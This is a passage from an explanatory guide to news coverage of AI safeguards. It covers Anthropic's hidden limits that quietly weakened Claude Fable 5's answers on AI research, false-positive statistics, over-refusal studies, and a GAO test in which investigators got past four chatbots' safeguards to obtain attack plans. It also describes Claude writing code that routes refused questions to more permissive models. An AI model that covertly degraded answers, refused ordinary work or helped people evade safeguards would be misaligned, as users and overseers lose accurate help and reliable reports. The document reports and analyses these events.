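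The frame fits this case better than the malfunction frame does, because nothing had broken and a more accurate classifier would not have resolved the objection. It also drew attention to who gets to set the rules and whether the people bound by those rules can see them, which error rates don't measure.

But this framing can make separate complaints look like one. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* distinguishes between anger that Anthropic withheld its best model from AI research at all and anger that it did so silently, and suggests that either alone would have caused an uproar. An on-screen notice addresses only the complaint about silence.

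Lambert was mainly in the second camp. He found the visible filters for security and biology frustrating but consistent, and he asked, "why isn't there a classifier to downgrade AI research requests?" Anthropic added one two days after the launch. Lambert gave the company credit for the quick change but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken answers without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Ball later thought Anthropic had quickly done the right thing and that its other measures were crude but basically necessary.

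Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of restriction. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, in effect wanted the same, so the reversal changed little for either of them. A reader who saw only that Anthropic had "walked back" its policy could easily think the restriction was gone. Engadget stated plainly that it was still in place.

### Does the restriction protect Anthropic's market position?

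The critics' larger argument, put together from several of them, runs as follows:

1. Users cannot correct for a limit that they cannot see.
2. Anthropic keeps for itself what it denies to others.
3. Therefore the restriction serves Anthropic's market position.

The claim about unseen limits holds up well. Someone who knows that a request has been blocked can try another model, hire an expert or complain, but someone who gets a quietly weakened answer may build on it. The LessWrong commenter whose request went to Opus 4.8 admitted that they would not have realized this without the notice, because the work was good. That is a single case, and it also suggests that a weaker model's help may be good enough for some research. Users also don't complain about errors they haven't noticed, so the company loses a reason and a means to fix them.

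Mowshowitz offers the best reply, which is that every AI company already limits some answers in ways users can't see, for example by training a model not to write sexual or violent material. That's true, but those limits mostly apply to everyone, so reviewers can find and describe them. Anthropic's limits applied only to particular requests, so a reviewer could test Fable 5 for a week, praise it, and never see the version that an AI researcher was getting.

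However, this premise doesn't support the conclusion about market position. A visible ban holds back competitors just as well as a hidden one, and perhaps better, since it catches more requests. The objection to secrecy is strong even without a theory about Anthropic's motives.

The claim that Anthropic keeps the ability for itself is also true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers and engineers make extensive use of Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters. Howard made this the centre of his case, writing that Anthropic was "allowing themselves, the current top lab, to use their top model" for frontier research. He argued that if fast progress is the danger, the leading lab should stop using its best model for this work and let everyone else use it, because then, by definition, the frontier would not advance.

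Under Howard's rule, the frontier could still advance, because a rival only slightly behind could use the model to build a better one. The rule would spread power more evenly, which may be what he cares about most. Willison's longer quotation includes Howard's remark that he wants to open up this kind of progress, not slow it. Fortune left that out, so its readers could think he wanted Anthropic to be more cautious.

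Anthropic's strongest answer is that the two uses carry different risks, because it has safeguards that a rival may lack. But this answer relies on Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguards.

The word "serves" in the critics' conclusion can mean two things. If it means that the restriction benefits Anthropic, the critics are almost certainly right. The company's terms ban work on competing products whether or not the competitor is careful, and the original limits appear under the heading "competitive use safeguards" in the revised system card. The evidence is much weaker for the other meaning, that profit was the real purpose and safety a cover story.

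Some evidence suggests the worry was sincere. In a February risk report, Anthropic had written about the danger of speeding up other developers. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that on June 4, five days before the launch, Anthropic called for an option to slow AI development. Anthropic may also have lost customers in the backlash. Latent Space, a newsletter, relayed one report that usage was moving from Anthropic to OpenAI. But losing customers wouldn't rule out a commercial motive, because a company can misjudge its own interest.

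Other evidence fits Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction less well. Goldman noted that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch. And in the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers and had not led to a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz saw a tension between that judgement and Anthropic's argument that the restriction was needed because the model could speed up AI research. Both can be true, since doubling is a very high bar and a smaller speed-up might still matter, but Anthropic would have done well to explain this.

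If Anthropic set these limits because it worried about rivals with weak safeguards, it should be willing to exempt a rival whose safeguards are as good as its own. A refusal would suggest that it wanted to hold back competitors. The system card's passage on the limits mentions no such exemption. Mowshowitz thinks the motives were probably mixed and that both are legitimate, but he criticises Anthropic for presenting the limits as purely a matter of safety. That seems about right, and readers should have learned at launch that the company stood to gain.

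### "Secret sabotage"

Fortune's headline attributes this phrase to researchers and developers, but the article attributes it to Ball. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) credits the research firm SemiAnalysis and others.

The word "secret" is only partly accurate. Anthropic published the policy on the first day, in the introduction to the 319-page system card, but left it out of the post that most people would read. A user whose request triggered the limits would have had no sign of it. "Hidden limits" conveys this without suggesting that nobody was told about the policy.

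"Sabotage" is harder to judge. It correctly conveys that the weakening was deliberate and aimed at somebody's work. It also suggests that Fable 5 would plant mistakes, which Anthropic had not announced. According to the original paragraph, as quoted by Mowshowitz, "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests", only with less effect on frontier development. Critics could reasonably doubt that a model can be helpful and deliberately less effective at the same time. The system card supports this doubt, since it reports that early prototypes of the limits caused repeated failures of reasoning. Anthropic reports that the launched version did not increase signs of distress in the model, but does not say whether the reasoning failures had stopped.

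"Sabotage" also implies hostility. That may describe Anthropic's attitude to the "actors most willing to violate" its terms, and by Mowshowitz's account the company later said it was mainly aiming at foreign adversaries. But it poorly describes Anthropic's attitude to a university researcher whom the classifier caught by mistake. Howard went further and wrote, "They've said they'll sabotage others who try." Anthropic had not said this. Fortune printed the sentence without comment, although Goldman's own summary of the policy was accurate.

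Ball wrote that the policy raised the status of the argument that safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He was warning that Anthropic had helped people who make that argument, not making it himself.

Pietro Schirano used the word again in November, after the policy had ended, in his complaint about Claude. Such suspicion is hard to disprove once a company has announced a limit that users could not detect.

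### Hidden limits and visible filters in the same story

Goldman distinguished this limit from the security and biology filters, explaining that the filters openly redirect users while the limit did not. Understanding AI and *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, also treated them separately.

Other outlets blurred the distinction between the hidden limits and the visible filters. Futurism wrote that "new safeguards" had frustrated researchers, who accused Anthropic of lobotomizing the model, but that phrase could cover every filter on Fable 5. The News International's headline implied that the safety guardrails in general had been invisible. Its article also claimed that the hidden limits were there to prevent distillation, which had a separate, visible filter.

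The News International covered the downside of making the limits visible unusually well. It quoted Anthropic's warning that visible safeguards are easier to work around and would therefore produce more false positives. Engadget left this downside out. Fortune quoted a spokesperson on the likelihood of more false positives but did not explain that visibility was a cause. A reader of either Engadget or Fortune could conclude that Anthropic had hidden the limits for no reason and could reveal them without any downside.

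Some of the criticism that Fortune quoted overstated the policy's scope. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Claude would turn "a bit dumb" for people who use AI to study Alzheimer's disease, but Anthropic had announced a narrower target. Neyshabur may still have been right to worry that the limits would reach further in practice, because the line between frontier development and other AI research is blurry and classifiers make mistakes.

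### Why 0.03% did not settle the matter

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about one request in 3,300. This is relevant to an objection about lost work, since a rule that rarely applies does less harm than one that often does. However, the figure is the company's own forecast, and it covers all traffic, including requests for recipes and cover letters. If, hypothetically, 1% of requests concerned machine learning and all the affected requests were in that group, the limits would affect about 3% of machine learning requests. Anthropic also did not estimate how many of the affected requests would be harmless.

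A separate objection is that secrecy burdens everyone who might be affected by the limits, including people who never trigger them. The effect is like that of a calculator whose maker announces that it will give a slightly wrong answer to one sum in 3,300, chosen by a rule the owner can't inspect. Most owners would never get a wrong answer, but everyone with an important sum would have to check it. The LessWrong essay reports that when its author asked friends who do safety research whether their own work would trigger the limits, almost none could tell.

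Mowshowitz defends the restriction but argues that it should be visible, even if that means it affects more requests. He would rather see an open switch to Opus in 0.3% of cases than a hidden limit in 0.03%. He thinks the open switch does less damage, despite being more frequent, because users don't have to wonder whether their other requests were limited.

Some critics objected to the hidden limits however rarely they applied, because they held that a tool should either do what it is asked or tell the user that it won't. Someone who thinks the danger is grave enough to justify some deception might reject that principle, but the low rate doesn't help decide whether it is right. The low rate also didn't guarantee that the limits would stay narrow. Users could not have noticed if Anthropic had later widened them, and might have attributed worse answers to an ordinary decline in quality.

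### System cards as a source for reporters

A system card is good evidence for what a company admits, especially when the admission is embarrassing, and reporters needed only the admission in this case. It is weaker evidence that a safeguard works as described, because the company chose the tests and ran most of them itself.

The card's 319 pages are an obstacle on launch day, when a reporter may have an hour or two. A quick comparison of the restrictions listed in the launch post and the card, followed by questions about any that appeared in only one, would have worked here. Researchers with a professional interest found the hidden limits first, and reporters who followed them on X got the story without reading the whole card. Relying on researchers in this way is sensible as long as the reporter then opens the card, which would have saved Engadget from its main error.

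Anthropic also revises cards after publishing them. On June 11 it replaced the paragraph with a description of the visible version and recorded the change in a changelog, without reprinting the old text. The new passage omits the 0.03% estimate. Anyone who checks the June stories against the current card will not find the wording that caused the uproar and has to rely on copies like Willison's. On June 25 Anthropic corrected the summary's rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. A reporter who had quoted the summary accurately two weeks earlier would now appear to have misquoted it, so it helps to save the file and give its date.

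## How often filters block harmless requests

In June 2026, Anthropic said Claude Fable 5's hidden limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, in the passage Willison copied, and its visible filters affected under 5% of sessions. Neither figure shows how often a restriction is applied by mistake, which is what readers of a story about a blocked greeting would most want to know.

To judge a story about a filter blocking harmless requests, a reader needs to know how many requests the filter screened, how many it blocked, how many of the blocked ones were harmless and how many harmful ones it missed. The company can get the first two numbers from its logs. To find out how many blocked requests were harmless, somebody has to read a sample of them and judge each one. The company doesn't know how many harmful requests the filter missed, since they look like any other answered request. It can only estimate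 that number by trying to get harmful requests past its own filter.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

In a hypothetical example, a filter screens 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. It blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. That is 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes, even though it lets 99.5% of harmless requests through.

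| Figure | Headline it supports | What the headline hides |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of blocks are mistakes | "AI filter almost always blocks the wrong people" | Hardly any harmless requests get blocked |
| 99.5% of harmless requests pass | "AI filter barely touches ordinary users" | Nearly everyone it does block is innocent |
| 99% of harmful requests blocked | "AI filter stops 99% of dangerous requests" | It blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one |
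| 5,000 harmless requests blocked | "Thousands of innocent requests blocked" | The total was a million |

All four headlines describe the same filter on the same day. A reporter who wrote that the filter is "wrong 98% of the time" would be mistaken, because it correctly classifies more than 99% of the requests it screens.

The general formula is

share of blocks that are mistakes = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]

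where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* dominates the result. To make half of its blocks correct, the filter in the example would have to cut *f* from 0.5% to about 0.01%.

This effect is older than chatbots. *Censorship Resistance* (2014), a paper on governments that filter internet traffic, calls it base rate bias. It warns that when a censor's false positive rate is at least as large as the share of traffic the censor is looking for, much or nearly all of the blocked traffic will be innocent.

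Nearly everyone blocked by a filter against a rare danger will be harmless, and this is true of almost any such filter, good or bad. A reporter who finds this pattern therefore hasn't shown that the filter is bad. The share of blocks that are mistaken also depends on who uses the product. If one request in 100 were harmful, the same filter would be mistaken in only a third of its blocks. The false positive rate is a better guide to quality, provided that the reader also knows how many harmful requests the filter catches.

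### Requests and sessions

Suppose that each call to a model has a 0.1% chance of a block, independently of the others. The chance of at least one block in *n* calls is

1 − 0.999^*n*

which is 4.9% for a session of 50 calls and 39% for a session of 500. Someone who asks for a recipe makes a call or two. A programming agent that works for hours can make hundreds.

A session rate of 5% could mean that the filters block about one call in 100, if sessions have five calls, or one in 10,000, if they have 500. Anthropic did not state the average session length in its launch post. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay published at the launch, criticized this omission and added that Anthropic was promoting Fable 5 for very long jobs, which give the filters the most chances to act.

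Blocks come in clusters, but the essay treats each risky call as having an independent chance of being blocked. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), a developer's guide from the week before Fable 5 came out, describes sessions in which one block led to blocks on every later message. If blocks cluster like this, fewer long sessions will contain a block than the formula predicts, but those that do will contain many.

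Blocks are also concentrated among certain users. Suppose one user in 20 is a biologist whom the filter blocks in every session, and it never blocks anyone else. The average would still be 5% of sessions, but no individual user would be blocked at that rate.

The published figure is also limited because it counts every trigger, including those from would-be attackers, professionals whose work Anthropic blocks on purpose, suspected attempts to copy the model, and mistakes. It is therefore only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken block. Most launch-week articles that gave a rate used this one, which is easy to mislabel. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic blocks Fable 5 on cyber, biology, chemistry* reported it as Anthropic's estimate of false positives, but Anthropic had not given one. A headline on the same small site, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions,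 Anthropic admits*, attached the average for all topics to one scientist's bug report about a greeting.

### What Anthropic counts as a false positive

In its August post on biology, Anthropic defined false positives as cases where classifiers fire on "out-of-scope content", meaning content that its rules don't cover. This definition excludes some harmless requests that filters block. For example, a penetration tester hired to break into a client's network is doing harmless work, but Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block penetration testing, so blocking the tester's requests would not count as a false positive.

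Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model in September, reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Users benefit either way, but the announcement doesn't separate the effect of this rule change from any improvement in the filter's accuracy.

The same announcement later describes the change as around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. Interventions include correct blocks, so this figure doesn't measure how often harmless requests are blocked. It could also fall by 60% while just as many sessions were interrupted, if sessions that used to have ten interruptions now had four. Without a starting rate, a reader can't tell whether a typical programmer will notice the change.

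### Outside tests of Fable 5

Companies that test AI models measured how often Fable 5's filters acted on their test questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm with access before the launch, recorded a switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, but on only 2% of the tasks in its test of professional work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collected results from other testers.

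| Test | Material | Refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional work tasks | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Ten tests of different kinds | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. The score on Vals AI's overall index hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5's filters must have blocked at least 37.6% of the set.

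Most of these are harmless exam questions, so the rates are closer to ordinary false positive rates than Anthropic's own figure is. They don't contradict that figure, because it covers sessions of real use and they cover test questions with a lot of science in them. The Decoder reported Anthropic's claim that under 5% of sessions were affected and continued, "But Artificial Analysis measured fallback routing in about eight percent of tasks". The "but" makes the second number look like a correction of the first.

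### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The tests above were designed to measure ability, and the blocks interfered. Researchers who study over-refusal write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, give them to a model and count how many it declines. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues released the best-known set, XSTest, which has 250 such prompts written by hand. OR-Bench followed in 2024. Both are now mainly useful as points of comparison for newer work.

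Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied how over-refusal develops. They trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse over 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest over 75%. But all three also learned to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together during training. Lu and colleagues found that the models processed the two kinds of prompt very similarly, so training them to refuse one also made them refuse the other more often.

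*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traced part of the problem to stock phrases in the training data. A typical training example answers a harmful request with "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and then gives reasons. Kim and Kim suspected that models learn to link the stock phrase to alarming words, so that "How do I blow up a balloon?" gets the same reply as a question about blowing up a house. They trained four open models on different versions of the same 256 safety examples and tested them on XSTest's harmless prompts.

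When trained on examples in the usual format, Llama-3.1-8B properly answered only 39% of these prompts. It answered 71% when the examples gave reasons without the stock phrase, and 80% when the reasons also named the particular act. But its compliance with harmful prompts also rose, from 2% on each of two test sets with the usual format to 4% and 5% with the best version. Another model, Mistral-7B, went from 49% to 83% on harmless prompts, and from at most 1% to 6% and 8% on the two harmful sets.

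This gives some support to users who think a single word got them blocked, but only when the model itself refused. Kim and Kim didn't test separate classifiers like those on Fable 5. Their models were also built for the experiment, so the 39% figure can't be taken as what Llama users experience.

### Does it matter who is asking?

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested whether refusals vary with identity. They gave 16 open models three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. Each of the roughly 127,000 prompts included one of 15 personas defined by race, gender, religion or disability.

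On average, the models refused 1.4% of the time on the logic task, 5.6% on politeness and 14.7% on offensiveness. Across tasks, they refused most often with a Black persona (14.7%) and least often with an able-bodied one (4.2%). The second-highest rate was for a white persona (12.3%), so any mention of race may have triggered refusals, in addition to any bias against a particular group.

The choice of model affected refusals far more than the persona did. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87% of prompts and the newer Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1%. Llama2-13B would have refused about 75% without a persona. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, while Google's newer Gemma models refused more. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of personas.

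In this kind of experiment, the model plays a persona, which is different from a user mentioning that she is Muslim. Some refusals were statements like "I am an AI and don't have personal opinions". The study therefore can't show whether a commercial chatbot blocks some groups of users more than others.

How researchers count refusals also affects the result. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues searched for openings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Kim and Kim had a language model judge each answer and counted partial or overcautious help as a failure, so the same chatbot could score worse in their study.

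*BioFirewall* (2026) shows that a model with a low refusal rate on harmless requests may also fail to refuse harmful ones. It reports how three Claude models responded to 844 records of biological sequences, some from toxins and some benign. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 37.6% of the benign sequences and 82.8% of the toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at telling them apart, declining 6.6% of the benign sequences and 76.4% of the toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of the sequences, including the toxins.

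### Anthropic's published error rates

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for one family of filters, Constitutional Classifiers. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains the filters on those examples. These filters mainly target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the rates below don't apply to Fable 5's cybersecurity filter or to its much broader biology filter.

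| Filter | Measured on | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, reported in 2025 | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused |
| Improved version | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% false positives |
| Chemical weapons version | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without the filter |
| Last-generation system, in the 2026 paper | Production queries | 0.073% refused |
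| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | Production queries | 0.038% refused |
| Two-stage version | Production queries | 0.036% refused |
| Final version | Production queries on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% refused |

The first three rows come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all of these researchers worked at Anthropic.

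The 2025 paper is easy to misquote because it reports results for two different filters. Its best-known result is that people paid to attack a prototype spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38-point increase in refusals belongs to a later filter, which Sharma and colleagues tested with automated attacks. A story that cited the 3,000 hours alongside the 0.38 points would wrongly imply that one filter produced both results.

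The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that this increase was not statistically significant. With a sample of this size, the true increase could be zero or somewhat larger than the one measured.

Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, about the 2026 paper, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries" and calls this an 87% drop from the original system. The paper defines the rate as the share of all queries refused, including harmful ones, so the post slightly exaggerates the filter's mistakes. The 87% figure is more doubtful because it compares the 0.05% of queries refused with a 0.38-point increase in the share of conversations refused by the original system, which had a different list of forbidden content. The paper's own table shows a drop of about a third, from 0.073% for the last-generation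 system to 0.05%. The two intermediate systems refused even less, but they cost more to run and attackers broke them more often.

Cunningham and colleagues got the 0.05% figure from a month of "shadow deployment", which normally means running a system alongside the live one and recording what it would have blocked. It is still the best figure of its kind here because it comes from real traffic and attackers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the same system. At one query in 2,000, a user would rarely see a refusal, but a service with 100 million queries a day would refuse 50,000 of them.

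### From test sets to daily use

Researchers fill a test set with hard cases on purpose, so its refusal rate will usually be far above the rate in daily use. The overall rate is an average, weighted by how common each kind of request is:

overall rate = (share of kind 1 × rate for kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × rate for kind 2) + …

Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmless prompts that sound harmful and 0.01% of other harmless prompts. If one in 1,000 harmless prompts sounds harmful, the model refuses about 0.03% of harmless prompts overall. If one in ten does, as might happen at a security company, it refuses about 2%. Only the company running the model knows what share of real prompts sound harmful.

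Sharma and colleagues saw a difference of this kind with their chemical weapons filter. It raised refusals in general traffic by 0.38 points, but they report that false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions. A chemist and a novelist could therefore give different but accurate accounts of the same filter.

Even with real conversations, a filter's refusal rate can differ from one dataset to another. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

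Public test sets also become less useful as developers train on them. Lu and colleagues trained their remedy for over-refusal on all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts, then listed XSTest among the five sets they tested it on, so the other four are better evidence. Most test sets consist of single short prompts, whereas a filter on a coding tool reads whole folders and long conversations, where many of the reported blocks occurred.

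### The figures that are missing

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5, its August update and its September announcement don't give the number of blocked requests, the share of blocks that were mistakes, or separate rates for doctors, programmers and other groups. The company has published percentage reductions, such as the 85% drop in biology fallbacks, without the starting rates.

Anthropic is well placed to fill some of these gaps. It keeps 30 days of Fable 5's traffic, and one of its stated purposes for doing so is to find and reduce false positives. If specialists read a random sample of about 400 blocked requests, they could estimate the share blocked by mistake to within five percentage points. They would disagree about some dual-use cases, and users might object to strangers reading their messages, but Anthropic already allows some human access to this data and logs that access.

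The number of missed harmful requests is much harder to estimate. In the illustrative example, only one of the 994,901 requests the filter let through was harmful, so a sample of any practical size would almost certainly miss it.

A company may also have decent reasons for silence. Detailed rates by topic could show attackers where a filter is weakest. The share of blocks that are mistaken would probably be very high, for the reasons in the example, and headlines might well report it without the explanation. That is a reason to publish it together with the false positive rate, but a press office would understandably rather publish neither.

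When a company publishes no figure, the omission starts with the company rather than the reporter. Reporters can still ask for the number and use outside measurements. Artificial Analysis published its figures, 2% for office work and 8% for science, on the day Fable 5 came out, so a story that week could have told readers that the filters rarely interrupted office work but interrupted science much more often.

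## What restrictions prevent and whom they burden

Reporters have plenty of material on how filters burden users, because a programmer whose request gets blocked can post a screenshot. Usually nobody outside the company hears about it when a filter stops an attack, so reporters have very little material on what filters prevent. The evidence on prevention comes mostly from companies describing the misuse they caught and from tests by people who intended no harm.

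### The misuse Anthropic caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, fraud, surveillance, biology and distillation. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so readers can't tell from them how common misuse is.

A hacking operation can be "disrupted" after it has done damage, as happened in several of Anthropic's cases. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, had already copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another case, criminals had stolen more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Banning their accounts presumably stopped some further attacks, but a story that says Anthropic foiled these operations gives it too much credit.

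The five biology cases show more about the filters:

- In one, a classifier blocked every request for help with a grant proposal on making a virus more transmissible. The requests came through a platform that resold access in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator was back within days.
- In another, a bird flu researcher worked for weeks with two of Claude's weakest models, because the filters on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.
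- In a third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
- The last two concerned venoms and toxins and went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop research on new compounds.

The resale platform's developer later changed it to use more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described the job as a way to reduce over-refusal.

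Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, so the first two cases don't count as prevented attacks, or the other three as missed ones. The cases show that a classifier can push people towards weaker models, which is a benefit if the weaker model helps them less. Fable 5's broader filter might have caught the poxvirus application, but by August Fable 5 was passing blocked virology questions to Opus 5, the model that drafted the application.

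### Why Fable 5 hardly appears

All the misuse cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one distillation case that involved Fable. In the same sentence that reports its clean record on hacking, Anthropic says Fable and Mythos have safeguards that "greatly reduce" their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The record could have other explanations, though readers will naturally attribute it to the safeguards.

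One possible explanation is limited access. Fable 5 was open to the public for about 66 of the roughly 270 days that the cases cover, and only a small group could use Mythos. Attackers whose set-up already worked on Opus had little reason to switch, and investigators need time to find a new operation. But Opus 5 became the fallback model only that summer and still appears in a case, so a model didn't need to be out for long to appear in one.

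Misuse may also have gone undetected. Someone skilled enough to get past the filter might look like an ordinary customer in the logs. Anthropic's 30-day record of Fable 5's traffic makes hiding misuse harder but not impossible.

The best evidence that the filters worked comes from an attempt to copy Fable. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills and gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The account is specific, but it is a single case reported by the company that built the filters.

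Anthropic could help readers choose between these explanations by publishing the number of blocked attempts on each model. Fable 5 should show many blocked attempts and few successes if filters prevented attacks, but few of either if people weren't trying to use it for attacks. To estimate undetected misuse, the company could pay testers to misuse the model secretly and count how many its investigators find.

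### The government's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok undercover in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, concludes that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards on every platform reacted, but the investigators got past them.

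ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. GAO tested each platform once and didn't disclose which one gave which result. Investigators then checked the plans with experts and visited some of the places named in them. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that GAO couldn't verify every step, and that one plan assumed an event on a date when there wasn't one.

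Four successes in four tests is strong evidence that a persistent person can get past the restrictions, but weaker evidence of how often attempts succeed. If each test had only an even chance of succeeding, all four would succeed one time in 16.

GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Its summary describes no comparison group that did the same job with a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate, and it's hard to tell how much the AI added.

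The test also took place before Fable 5 came out, and neither scenario involved hacking or biological weapons, the main targets of that model's filters. A story that cites GAO as proof that Fable 5's filters fail is therefore wrong. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring, but only another test could confirm this.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy, so over 99% were acceptable by the company's own count. GAO nevertheless judged the result of the whole conversation to be dangerous. Scoring individual answers can't determine whether someone left with a usable plan, which is what matters here.

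The coverage mostly used the failure frame. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) uses it in the headline, and GAO's findings support the wording. ABC News was less precise in its first sentence, which suggests that all the platforms produced bombing plans, when only two did. It later gave the details readers needed to judge the test, including that GAO ran it only once per platform.

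A larger test in March by CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had a similar result. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of ten chatbots helped users who posed as teenagers planning violence, across more than 700 responses. That test is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot because it named the companies, while GAO's is more useful for learning whether the help would work in practice.

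### The biology trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that GAO's test lacked by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for a set of tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

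So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 7% to 14%, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant in a trial of this size. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks.

The trial is good evidence that a chatbot from mid-2025 could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist. Anthropic says its own models from that period were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its newest models.

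The trial by Hong and colleagues can't settle that question, because the models have improved a great deal since. Beginners may still struggle to handle cells and liquids without ruining them, but better advice could also fix more of their mistakes. The trial also left out trained scientists, and the people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists. Repeating the trial with 2026 models and with both beginners and trained scientists would be much more useful than arguing further about the old result.

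### Lost work and weaker answers

The burden filters place on users is easier to see than the benefits, but nobody has totaled either. The total burden depends on how many harmless requests filters stop and how much each block burdens the user. If filters stop a million harmless requests a week and each block takes five minutes of a user's time, users lose about 83,000 hours, or the working week of some 2,000 people. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the real figure is a tenth of that or ten times as much.

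When a request goes to a fallback model, the user loses only the difference in performance between the two models on that task. That loss may be close to nothing for a question about a rash and large for a programming job that changes models halfway through.

Some of the burdens that restrictions place on users go unrecorded, as do the attacks they prevent. A student who abandons a malware project after being blocked twice doesn't file a bug report, and a doctor who is blocked and goes back to a textbook doesn't post about it.

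### The terms of trusted access

Companies answer many of these complaints by pointing to trusted access programmes. Anthropic revised its programme for security work in October 2026, and the programme now has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Anthropic places each applicant in the highest tier they qualify for.

| Condition | Anthropic's terms, October 2026 |
|---|---|
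| Who can apply | Organisations for any tier; individuals on a paid plan for Defense Access only |
| Identity | Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person applying |
| Waiting time | Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, possibly with more questions |
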